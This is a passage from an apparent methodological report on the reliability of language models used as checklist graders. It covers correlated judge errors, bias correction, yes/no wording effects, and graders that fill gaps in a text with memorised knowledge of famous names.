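Majority voting works well when checkers err independently and each is right more often than wrong. If five independent checkers are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time. But the typical checker wrongly accepts about three quarters of the invalid comments, so adding more checkers like it makes the majority more likely to accept an invalid comment.

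The other condition is that the voters make different mistakes. One can test this by calculating what fourteen independent checkers would do if each had a true positive rate of 96% and a true negative rate of 25%, and comparing the result with what Jain and colleagues measured:

| Outcome | Independent errors (calculated) | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid comments that all fourteen miss | 2% | 26% |
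| Invalid comments that a majority vote catches | 4% | 19% |
| Invalid comments that a veto by four catches | 48% | 31% |
| Valid comments that a veto by four rejects | 0.2% | 4.5% |

About a quarter of the invalid comments fooled all fourteen checkers, so no voting rule can catch them. Letting a single checker veto a comment would catch most of the others, but could reject up to 42% of the valid comments, since the checkers unanimously accepted only 58% of them. The veto would have been a good remedy if the checkers' errors had been independent.

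Asking the same model repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) formed juries by sampling one model several times on a test of picking the better of two answers. The correlation between the errors of repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models (2025) and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. A correlation of 1 would mean that every vote fails on the same items. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. A formula that accounted for the correlation predicted the juries' accuracy to within two points, while the usual formula for independent voters was typically eight or nine points off.

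Mixing models from different companies helps, but not by much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item. The nine models carried as much information as 2.2 independent voters, and their majority was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. On a second set of sentences, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 points. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Kohli also tried weighting the votes by each model's accuracy, along with other established methods, but none closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

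More capable models make fewer errors but seem to share more of them. Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all from 2026, were each 91% to 93% accurate at choosing the better of two answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. Adding weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was correct slightly less often (91.5%) than the majority vote of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone (93.3%).

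A different type of model does not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. Where a decision model was confidently wrong, the language models made the same error in more than 85% of their verdicts. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about half.

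One result seems to contradict this. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had models check yes/no items and found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research reports. That is still more than chance, because if two models each erred independently on 8% of the items, only about 4% of the items that either got wrong would be ones that both got wrong. A panel of these models would remove some errors, but far fewer than if their errors were independent.

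### Correcting the score with known error rates

If voting cannot remove the bias, one can measure it and subtract it. The method comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models, starting from the formula that gave the expected score in the 40-item example. With the score written as "observed yes rate" and the base rate as "true rate", one can rearrange that formula as:

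observed yes rate = (1 − true negative rate) + true rate × (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed yes rate + true negative rate − 1) / (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1)

For the document in the 40-item example, this is (0.876 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.126 / 0.21 = 0.60, which matches its correct score of 60%.

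With these error rates, the grader gives an average score of 75% to a document that meets none of the checklist items and 96% to one that meets all of them. The average scores of all other documents fall within that 21-point range. A score of 87.6% is 12.6 points above the bottom of the range, or 60% of the way up.

Stretching 21 points back to 100 also multiplies every error by nearly five (1 / 0.21 = 4.8). If the observed rate is 88.6% instead of 87.6%, the corrected rate is 64.8%, nearly five points higher. Even if the error rates are exactly right and the errors on different items are independent, chance moves the score of a 40-item document by about five points in either direction (one standard deviation), which becomes 24 points after the correction. Observed scores below 75% or above 96% produce corrected rates below zero or above 100%. For the average of a hundred documents, the chance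 error after correction is only about 2.4 points, so with a grader this weak the correction is useful for averages but almost useless for ranking individual companies or papers.

The correction magnifies errors less when the grader is more accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it for GPT-5.4, which judged whether two review comments on a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 had a true positive rate of 87.1% and a true negative rate of 96.8%. At those rates, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes 1.2 points in the corrected rate.

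The error rates are also estimates. If the true negative rate in the example were 30% instead of 25%, the corrected score would be 67.7%, and at 20% it would be 47.5%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) shows the effect of having very few labels. It used a model to judge whether recommended products and films were really in a catalogue. The model's true negative rate for films was based on three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected figures came out below zero. The section "Testing a grader against human coders" covers how to estimate the rates from a human-coded sample.

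No correction can help if the grader always gives the same answer. In one test described in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge meant to find defects in the conversations of automated transaction agents reported none, a result that was compatible with almost any number of defects.

### Regression on human-labelled feedback

Jain and colleagues apply the same equation to all 196 pairings of a writer and a checker at once. For each pairing, they know what share of the writer's comments the checker marked valid. The 42 unknowns are the true share of valid comments for each of the fourteen writers and two error rates for each of the fourteen checkers. They search by computer for the values that best reproduce the observed shares while staying close to the human labels where these exist. They got the best results when they gave the true negative rates ten times the weight of the true positive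 rates.

The human labels are essential. Good feedback with accurate checkers can produce the same 196 numbers as worse feedback with lenient checkers, and nothing in the numbers themselves shows which is the case. Without labels, the regression was off by up to 15.8 points. With labels for one writer, it was about as good as the best vote, and with five it did better:

| Method | Largest error in the share of valid feedback |
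|---|---|
| Worst single checker | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote | 14.8 points |
| Majority vote after repairing missing answers | 4.8 points |
| Veto by four of fourteen, after repair | 2.8 points (4.4 on held-out sets) |
| Regression without human labels | 15.8 points |
| Regression with labels for five writers | 1.2 points |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks. Each test used five of the six labelled sets for calibration, which left only one set to test on, and 1.2 points is the average error over the six possible splits. The six writers were also very similar, with between 86.5% and 95.4% valid comments. Ignoring the checkers and guessing that each writer was as good as the average of the other five would give an average error of 2.3 points. The regression therefore roughly halves the error of that guess, but it requires about 5,000 human labels.

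### Whether the error rates carry over

Both the correction and the regression assume that a checker's error rates stay the same on new material. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption and add that the rates could depend on the type of mistake or on who wrote the feedback. Their low final error suggests that the rates were stable enough across six similar writers on one task.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the assumption and found a case where it fails badly. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B (2025) and Qwen 2.5 7B (2024), answered exam questions, and Mistral Large judged whether each answer was right. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from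 19 to 49 points.

The reason was that Mistral Large could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The sum of its true positive and true negative rates, minus one, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, which starts from the average of the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust it, got the direction right, with an estimate of 14.9 points ahead. In mathematics, the judge's quality did not differ significantly between the two models, but the correction with shared rates still produced a clear difference of 8.9 points when the true difference was 0.3.

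The same could easily happen with documents. Suppose someone measures a true negative rate of 25% on clearly written policies, then grades a vague policy full of phrases that resemble commitments, where the rate is only 10%. If the vague policy meets 60% of the items, it will score 93.6% on average, and the correction will lower this only to 88.6%. The corrected score looks more trustworthy than the raw one, but it is still 28.6 points too high, compared with 33.6 before the correction.

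Qwen3-Max's false yes answers on PRISMA clustered in certain items, so its overall true negative rate applies only to papers that fail the same items in roughly the same proportions. Correcting each item separately would avoid this problem, but the formula divides by zero for items that the grader always marks yes.

A model can be strict on one task and lenient on another. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was strict when it checked records of coding work, often treating optional steps as requirements, but more lenient on research reports, where it accepted partial reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern. Error rates from one kind of document should therefore not be used for another without a new human-coded sample.

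### From code feedback to documents, and newer models

A checker of programming feedback has to work out what the program does and what the pupil intended, whereas a checklist grader mostly has to find a statement in a document and compare it with a rule. The feedback in this study was also written by language models, whose text is fluent and plausible even when it is wrong. These differences make the study's error rates a poor guide to those to expect on a company policy. The arithmetic still applies, as does the danger of testing a grader on material with few failures. The low true negative rate is also not limited to code. GPT-4o rejected only about a third of the unmet items on PRISMA, although it did much better on two other medical checklists.

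Models from 2026 did much better in tests. In the study by Peng and colleagues, people labelled 1,615 yes/no items on model-written research reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) of 94.7%, Claude Opus 4.7 91.7% and GPT-5.4 91.4%. The typical checker in the study by Jain and colleagues would have scored 60.5% on this measure. On the much longer records of coding work, the same three models scored between 85.0% and 89.4%.

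Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, come closer to auditing. They had bankers label 2,464 checklist items for spreadsheets, presentations and other files that models had produced for 24 investment-banking tasks. The bankers labelled 66.3% of the items as met, so a checker that always said "met" would be 66.3% accurate. The paper therefore reports the F1 score for unmet items, which would be zero for that checker and about 0.38 for one that correctly identified 96% of met items and 25% of unmet items. With software that let the models open the files and run calculations, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.895, GPT-5.4 0.892 and the newer GPT-6.1-Sol 0.849.

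At this level, the correction makes little difference. A grader with both rates at 92% would give the document that deserves 60% an average score of 58.4%.

The newer models do not all lean towards yes either. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which compared model judges with legal experts, GPT-5.4 gave about 1.3 false no answers for every false yes, and the Claude and Gemini judges gave more than three. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models compare answers to difficult questions with the correct solutions. At least 96.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were false yes answers. On the items where nearly all the judges agreed, all of GPT-5.5's and GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were false no answers.

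The ten models were right 96.5% of the time on average, but that figure is probably too high. Vaugrante and Hagendorff accepted the models' own verdict as the truth whenever at least 90% of the combinations of model and settings agreed, as they did on 553 of the 600 items. Under that rule, the invalid comments that fooled all fourteen checkers in the study by Jain and colleagues would have counted as valid, and the checkers would have been marked correct.

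Peng and colleagues used independent human labels, but removed about 6% of the items because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify. Real checklists contain such items, and models do worse on them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic graders, reports that 18 judges had balanced accuracies of 56% to 85% on the harder half of a set of disputed items. It also finds that judges that work from a list of criteria still fail mostly by accepting too much. On science questions, one weak judge wrongly accepted 19.8% and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

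## Splitting a judgement into yes/no questions, and how wording moves the answers

Committees of methodologists wrote the items on the medical checklists, but someone grading a broad quality such as clarity has no such list. Different models asked to score such a quality from 1 to 5 give the same text quite different scores, probably in part because nothing defines the difference between a 3 and a 4. In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing the score with a set of yes/no questions. They presented the work at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in November 2025.

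### How CheckEval builds a checklist

First, people choose a criterion and divide it into narrower parts. For the fluency of a summary, the parts are formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. Lee and colleagues left this step to people because models tended to mix up criteria such as coherence and fluency.

Next, people write a few questions for the parts, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" GPT-4o (2024) then adds questions about related matters (are all sentences complete?) and more specific ones (are proper nouns spelled correctly?). A model filters out questions that repeat others, belong to a different criterion, or for which "yes" would not mean better quality. For fluency, four questions grew to 39, of which 35 remained after filtering.

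Finally, the grader answers the questions, and the score is the share of yes answers. In one published example, Mistral Large answered eight questions about how natural a chatbot's reply sounded. It answered yes to all but one, which asked whether each sentence related to the topic, so the score was 0.88. Almost any modern chatbot would pass some of the other questions, such as whether the reply avoided major grammatical errors.

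Because "yes" always means better quality, a grader that tends to answer yes inflates the score on every item. If half the questions were worded so that "yes" meant worse quality, this bias would largely cancel out in the total.

### More agreement between models

Lee and colleagues tested the method with twelve models from 2024 or earlier: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and nine open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. The models graded 1,600 news summaries and a set of chatbot replies, all of which people had already rated. The main comparison was with G-Eval, an established method in which the model gives a single score.

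With the checklist, the average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.40 to 0.48 on the summaries and from 0.48 to 0.55 on the replies. Most of the gain on the summaries came from models that had done badly with single scores. GPT-4o rose from 0.32 to 0.50 and Mistral Small from 0.18 to 0.45, while GPT-4 Turbo rose only from 0.51 to 0.52.

The models also agreed more with each other, by 0.45 on average. This figure matches the rise in Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among several raters that is related to kappa, averaged over both sets of texts and all the groups of models in the study. Lee and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, another such measure, which rises by only 0.23 on average and by 0.04 for the three GPT models on chatbot replies. The checklist makes models more consistent, but how much depends heavily on the measure.

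Neither measure shows that the answers are right. A narrow question leaves less room for interpretation, so models tend to give the same answer, even when it is wrong. The fourteen checkers of programming feedback sometimes agreed on a wrong answer.

One result in the study suggests that this concern is real. On questions about whether a summary was relevant, the three largest open models agreed with each other at 0.88, three human annotators agreed at 0.53, and all six together agreed at 0.49. Of the 15 pairs these six raters form, three are two models, three are two humans, and nine are a model and a human. For the overall figure to be 0.49, the mixed pairs would have to average roughly 0.35. This estimate is rough because the 0.88 comes from a larger set of summaries. The models evidently agreed with each other much more than with the people, although Lee and colleagues describe the agreement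 between humans and models as high.

The questions may also fail to capture the criterion, so even a grader that answers every question correctly could misjudge a document. When three people filled in the checklist for 20 summaries, their scores correlated at 0.69 with the original human ratings. Some of the mismatch on fluency may come from the original raters, who often cared more about readability than correct grammar.

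### Weighting the items

CheckEval counts every question equally, although some matter more than others. Wei, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *RocketEval*, tried to learn the weights from existing ratings. GPT-4o writes five to ten questions for each user request to a chatbot, and a small, cheap model answers them. Each question adds the model's probability of "yes" to the total, so 55% "yes" against 45% "no" adds 0.55. A statistical model then adjusts the weights so that the totals better match ratings from people or from a stronger model. On one engineering problem with seven questions, where equal weights would have been 0.143 each, the question about the radial stress received 0.296 and an easy one about the inner radius received 0.069.

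Wei and colleagues tested this with thirteen small models from 2024. Reweighting increased agreement with human verdicts on individual answers for five models and reduced it for eight. It helped more with ranking twelve chatbots by overall quality, where eight models improved and none got worse. Lee and colleagues also tried fitted weights, which made ten of their twelve models slightly worse.

Weighting the items cannot correct a wrong answer. If the grader marks an item yes for every document, that item adds the same amount to every score, whatever its weight. Fitting the weights to past ratings would also be questionable for a compliance checklist, because whoever sets the standard should decide how much each requirement matters.

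### Five ways to ask about a clause

People who answer surveys tend to agree with a statement whatever it says. Psychologists call this acquiescence, and one estimate puts the effect at around 10%. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do the same, using nine tasks on legal texts, such as deciding whether a sentence defines a term or whether a clause bars a company from competing. Seven tasks were in English, one in German and one in Polish. Braun put each question in five ways:

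| Wording | Example | Answer that means "valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | What kind of clause is this, "Valid" or "Void"? | Valid |
| Yes/no | Is this clause valid? | Yes |
| Agreement | Do you agree that this clause is valid? | Yes |
| Negated agreement | Don't you agree that this clause is valid? | Usually yes |
| Disagreement | Do you disagree that this clause is valid? | No |

In English, Braun found that all five models gave more negative answers with the yes/no wording than with the neutral wording, by 31% to 203%. An acquiescent model would instead choose "yes" more often than it had chosen "valid". Braun concludes that models are biased towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. Four of the models date from 2024 and the fifth, Mistral Small, from January 2025.

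The wording clearly affects the answers, but the published counts do not support a general bias towards "no". The correct answer was negative for 50.5% of the English questions, or 50.8% without the task on liability caps:

| Model | Negative answers, neutral wording | "No", yes/no wording | "No", without the liability task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 28% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 50% |
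| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 52% |

With the neutral wording, every model gave too few negative answers, so a large part of the rise in "no" answers was a correction. In one task, for example, Braun asked whether a clause restricts a party from doing business with the other party's customers, and the neutral and yes/no versions differed only in the permitted answers. All five models answered "Restricted" for all 84 clauses when the options were "Restricted" and "Unrestricted", and were right half the time. They were right 94% to 98% of the time when the options were "Yes" and "No".

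Three models answered "no" too often overall, but nearly all of the excess "no" answers came from the liability task. Under the instructions for this task, a time limit on bringing claims counted as a cap on liability, but the question was only whether the clause specified a cap. The models may have taken "cap" to mean a maximum amount. GPT-4o found only 209 of the 623 clauses that qualified. This looks more like a strict reading of one item than a general tendency to answer "no". Across all the English tasks, the yes/no wording lowered GPT-4o's true positive rate from 81% to 68% and raised its true negative rate from 55% to 94%.

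The disagreement wording is the important test of Braun's conclusion, because there "no" means agreement. Braun reports that four of the five models again answered "no" more often than they had answered the neutral question negatively. But an unbiased model could produce the same result, since reversing a question turns every former "yes" into a "no".

A fairer measure of bias is the total number of "no" answers to the yes/no question and its reversal. A consistent model answers "no" to one of the two, so its total should equal the number of English questions, 3,394. In Braun's main table, the total is 3,621 for GPT-4o, a slight excess of "no", and between 2,400 and 2,822 for the other four models, an excess of "yes". However, the table may have the two answers swapped for this wording, because it lists as "yes" the counts that Braun's description of the scoring implies are "no". If so, three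 models are biased towards "no", Llama 3.1 8B has no bias and Gemma is biased towards "yes". Either way, the five models do not share a bias towards "no".

Braun found no clear pattern in German and Polish. The yes/no wording more than tripled Mistral Small's negative answers in German and reduced GPT-4o's by 24%. Braun tested only one task in each language, so it is impossible to tell whether the language or the task made the difference.

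Other research also suggests that the direction of the bias varies. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to answer negatively when a question is yes/no instead of multiple choice. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly biased towards yes and others towards no. It therefore measures accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no, and reports the lower figure, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

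### A habit of saying "no" and a low standard

GPT-4o said "no" too often in Braun's test, yet it gave many false yes answers on the PRISMA checklist. This is surely partly because a whole paper contains more text that could be mistaken for the missing statement than a single clause does. But a model could also favour the word "no" and still give too many false yes answers on the same document, because its preference for a word is separate from how strictly it judges whether an item is met.

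Suppose the strength of evidence for an item runs from 0 to 10 and the rule requires an 8, but a lenient grader uses a threshold of 4. The grader is also biased towards "no", so it answers "yes" to "Does the policy contain this?" only at 5 or above, and "yes" to "Is this missing?" only at 3 or below. A passage with a strength of 6 still gets a false "yes" to the first question. The bias changes the answers only when the evidence lies between 3 and 5, where the grader answers "no" to both questions.

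*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) makes this separation when measuring how readily models decide to act. Some models said "yes" only 15% to 20% of the time when asked whether an action was wise. With one exception, they also said "yes" only 9% to 26% of the time when the question was reversed, for example to ask whether the action was unwise. These models would have seemed cautious if asked only the first question and eager to act if asked only the second.

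### Checking an item with a reversed copy

The invented safety policy, in which a committee advises on releases but nobody can stop one, shows how to test for such a habit. One can ask about this in three ways:

| Wording | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Which is true of the policy: "someone named can stop a release" or "nobody named can stop a release"? | Nobody can |
| Positive | Does the policy give a named person or body the power to stop a model's release? | No |
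| Reversed | Does the policy leave every named person and body without the power to stop a model's release? | Yes |

The reversed question has to be the exact opposite of the positive one, so that exactly one of them deserves a yes. "Does the policy forbid the committee to stop a release?" would not work, because a policy can fail to grant a power without forbidding it. Here is how four kinds of grader would answer:

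| Grader | Neutral | Positive | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | Nobody can | No | Yes |
| Counts advice as power | Someone can | Yes | No |
| Habitually says yes | Nobody can | Yes | Yes |
| Habitually says no | Nobody can | No | No |

The reversed copy reveals the problem with the last two graders because their answers to it contradict their other answers. Without it, the grader that habitually says no would look perfect on this item. The grader that counts advice as power is consistently wrong on all three wordings, so its error can be found only by comparing its answers with a human reference.

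The pull towards "yes" over a whole checklist can be measured as the share of yes answers on the original items plus the share on the reversed items, minus 1. If a grader says yes to 30 of 40 original items and 16 of the 40 reversed ones, the pull is 0.75 + 0.40 − 1 = 0.15. The document meets 75% of the checklist according to the original items and 60% according to the reversed ones. Averaging the two, which gives 67.5%, removes the pull if it is equally strong in both wordings.

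Reversing the items does not detect or correct a low standard. The lenient grader in the earlier 40-item example marks 87.6% of the items as met for a document that deserves 60%. If it is consistent, it answers yes to 12.4% of the reversed items, so the measured pull is zero and the average is still 87.6%. Counting the contradictory pairs also helps, because a "yes" to both versions of one item and a "no" to both versions of another cancel out in the total.

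The two versions should go into separate prompts. Wei and colleagues gave models a checklist with the earlier items already answered, either all "yes" or all "no". These answers changed how the models answered the next item, and did so more often when there were more earlier items.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed criteria for grading medical chatbot answers. Their judge, Qwen2.5 7B (2024), should have changed its verdict every time, but it did so in 16.8% of the pairs for answers written by one model and 32.2% for those written by another. These figures may exaggerate the problem, since another small model wrote the reversed criteria, and a criterion and its apparent opposite can both be false. When the researchers kept the criterion and replaced an answer intended to meet it with one intended to violate it, the verdict changed in only 37.7%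 of the pairs.

A model may contradict itself because it prefers the word "yes" or "no", chooses whichever option the prompt lists last, or overlooks a negation, and the contradiction alone does not show which. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated several such causes by varying the question, the order of the options and their labels. The tests covered ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on moral dilemmas, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to documents. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) without extended reasoning had a total bias of −0.91, made up of −0.70 towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards the option printed last.

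GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) showed almost no bias towards either answer when the options were "yes" and "no". But when Huang labelled the options A and B, it favoured whichever letter meant agreement with the question, by 0.42. Testing the model with an ordinary reversed copy of the question, answered "yes" or "no", would not have revealed this bias. Numbered ratings have a similar weakness. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers attached to rating levels without changing their descriptions, and this affected every model it tested to some degree.

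Huang's results also suggest a way to avoid fixed answer options. The model under test stated its decision in its own words, and a second model, the judge, recorded which option it had chosen. Judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both recorded. A checklist grader could likewise describe the committee's power under the policy, and a second step could turn that description into a yes or no. This should reduce how much the wording of the answer options affects the result, but if the grader wrongly describes an advisory committee as able to stop a release, the answer will still be a false yes.

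## Texts that do not contain the answer

Language models learn a lot about well-known people and companies during training. If a document does not address a checklist item, a grader may therefore answer from that knowledge, even when its instructions limit it to the document. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested three current models for this, using short texts about people with famous names.

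### Famous names in ordinary texts

Wang and Song took the 995 people whose English Wikipedia pages had the most views over the previous year, mostly actors, athletes, musicians and politicians. For each name they wrote a few sentences about an ordinary person. The model had to label that person's occupation, age bracket, country of residence and gender, using only what the text stated or clearly implied. If the text did not give enough information, the correct answer was "cannot determine". There were four kinds of text:

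| The text | Example | Correct occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the famous person's life | The person is a plumber in Winnipeg | The category for plumbers |
| Contradicts it indirectly | The person fixes leaking pipes and installs boilers | The category for plumbers |
| Confirms it | A singer's namesake is also a singer | The category for singers |
| Omits the information | The person recently joined a community choir | Cannot determine |

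The models also received up to four other versions of each text, each with a different name in place of the famous one. One replacement had the same first name, one had the same surname, one differed by a letter or so, and one was unrelated. Since only the name changed, a different answer for the famous name suggests that the model used information about that person from its training.

Wang and Song ran the test in October 2026 on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. Asked directly, the models recognised 93% to 99% of the famous people. When the text contradicted what they knew, none of them ever gave the remembered answer. When the text omitted the information, one of the three models used its memory. The table shows how much more often each model gave the famous person's real details for the famous name than for the unrelated name, in percentage points:

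| Model | Occupation | Age bracket | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 17.0 | 14.9 | 6.8 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered "cannot determine" every time on these three questions. Gemini recognised as many of the people as GPT-5.6 Luna, so recognising a person does not necessarily lead a model to answer from outside the text. When a text described Sheryl Crow as liking long walks and keeping a vegetable garden, Luna chose "entertainment" as her occupation and explained that she "is identified as an entertainer". Names that shared only a first name or surname with these people did not lead to such answers.

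All three models often made the mistake of inferring gender from the name alone, whether or not the name was famous. Claude did so for about 22% of the famous names and 17% of the unrelated ones.

In a second test, the models read notes about job applicants and rated their suitability for a senior leadership role from 1 to 10. When the note mentioned only hobbies, a famous name raised Gemini's average rating by 0.28 points, from a base of 1.08. Luna's average rose by 0.22 points, but this increase was not statistically significant in the data Wang and Song had set aside for confirmation. Claude gave almost every applicant a 5. The rating scale had no "cannot determine" option, which may be why famous names affected Gemini's answers in this test but not in the first.

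### True of the person but unsupported by the text

A label can be true of the famous person without having any support in the text, and the reverse is also possible. Here are the four combinations for a text about someone who has a famous singer's name:

| | True of the famous singer | Not true of the famous singer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the text | "Singer", when the text describes a singer | "Plumber", when the text describes a plumber |
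| Not supported by the text | "Singer", when the text mentions only a vegetable garden | "Athlete", when the text mentions only a vegetable garden |

The task is to record what the text contains, so both labels in the top row are correct and both in the bottom row are wrong. Nearly all of Luna's errors were in the bottom-left cell. In 359 cases, it gave an occupation, age bracket or country when the text had none and the correct answer was "cannot determine". Of these answers, 354 (98.6%) were true of the famous person, so someone who checked them against an encyclopedia would wrongly conclude that Luna was almost perfect.

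Human coders who recognise the name can make the same mistake, and if the human reference labels contain that mistake, the model's error will count as a correct answer. A random sample may also include few documents that mention a famous name but omit the relevant information.

The size of these errors depends on whom the text is about. Luna's excess on occupation was 30.7 points for people who had attracted steady attention over the year, but 7.3 points for those whose fame came in a single month. In a dataset labelled this way, texts about the most famous people would appear to contain more information than they do.

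### Instructions that discourage abstention

Wang and Song then added one sentence to the prompt. One version was a threat: the labels would be checked against experts' labels, and "annotators with low accuracy are removed from the project". Another promised a bonus for every specific answer, and a third told the model to work as fast as possible. Luna's excess changed as follows, in percentage points:

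| Added sentence | Occupation | Age bracket | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 14.9 | 6.8 |
| Work fast | 20.0 | 16.8 | 11.0 |
| Threat | 25.7 | 23.1 | 16.6 |
| Bonus for specific answers | 29.3 | 27.4 | 14.6 |

The bonus directly discourages "cannot determine", so its effect is easy to understand. The threat is more worrying because it resembles what a careful person might write to get better answers. It requires accuracy without defining it, and an occupation the model remembers is accurate in the ordinary sense even if the text doesn't state it. Wang and Song recommend defining accuracy as agreement with the text and avoiding penalties for abstention. Such penalties also encourage models to guess on factual questions (see "Whether a grader's confidence matches its accuracy").

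None of these sentences moved Claude or Gemini by more than 0.1 points on the three questions. Even under pressure, all three models almost never chose a remembered answer that contradicted the text.

### A reminder or a masked name

Luna's excess fell to zero on all three questions when the input included a reminder that the person might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure. Replacing the name with a placeholder instead had the same effect.

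The reminder reduced Luna's accuracy at recognising gender from 85.9% to 77.7% on texts whose pronouns indicated it. Extra abstentions account for only about three of those eight points, so the reminder also led to more wrong labels. Masking names raised all three models' accuracy on such texts to 100%, because the pronouns were then the only evidence of gender. But masking requires software that finds every name, and it is unsuitable when the task depends on who the person is.

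One can also test whether names affect a grader by running every text with and without the name and comparing the answers. This doubles the number of requests but doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Luna's answers differed in 12.5% of cases, Claude's in 6.3% and Gemini's in 1.6%.

### A company known for something its policy omits

Wang and Song studied texts about people, so applying their result to company documents is an extrapolation. Suppose a well-known AI developer regularly lets outside experts test its models before release, and newspapers have often reported this. In its written safety policy, the company says only that it tests every model thoroughly. The checklist includes the question "Does the policy commit the company to testing by outside experts before release?"

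A checklist might ask whether a well-known company's policy requires it to use outside experts. If the company uses them but could stop without breaking the policy, the correct answer is no. A grader that fills gaps in the text with information from its training may answer yes. If a little-known competitor published the same policy word for word, the grader would have no such information to draw on and would correctly answer no.

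If the two companies' identical policies omit ten practices from a 40-item checklist, and the famous company is known to follow all ten, a grader that filled these gaps at Luna's rate for occupations would give the famous company 1.7 false yes answers on average. Its score would be about four percentage points higher than its competitor's. This is much less than the 28 points that the lenient grader added in the earlier 40-item example, but it could change the order of companies with similar scores.

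The effect could be larger or smaller for company policies. The texts about people were only a few sentences long, while a policy runs to many pages and contains passages that a grader could mistake for the missing commitment. Models may also have retained less about a company's testing practices than about a singer's occupation. The closest evidence on companies is old. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) describes headlines that GPT-3.5 judged differently after the names of Facebook and the drug company Allergan were removed, probably because it had learned about both companies in training.

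Masking may also reduce accuracy more in company documents. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini (2024) read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and estimate the risk of a credit downgrade. The estimates predicted actual downgrades less well when software had masked names, numbers and other identifying details. The calls took place after the model's training data ended, so memory of the outcomes probably doesn't explain why the full text worked better. Masking sometimes led the model to quote a different passage or to interpret the same passage differently.

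Finding a commitment in a policy should require less background knowledge than forecasting a downgrade, so a checklist grader would probably lose less from masking. It still makes sense to mask only the company's name and products and leave the numbers in. Wu and colleagues warn that even then, a model can often identify the company from the rest of the text.

### "Not stated" as an allowed answer

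A grader that may answer only yes or no cannot report that a document does not address the subject. Whether "no" is then correct depends on the item. If a policy does not mention outside testing, "no" is the correct answer to "Does the policy commit the company to outside testing?" It may be the wrong answer to "Does the company use outside testing?", because the company may use outside testing without mentioning it in the policy.

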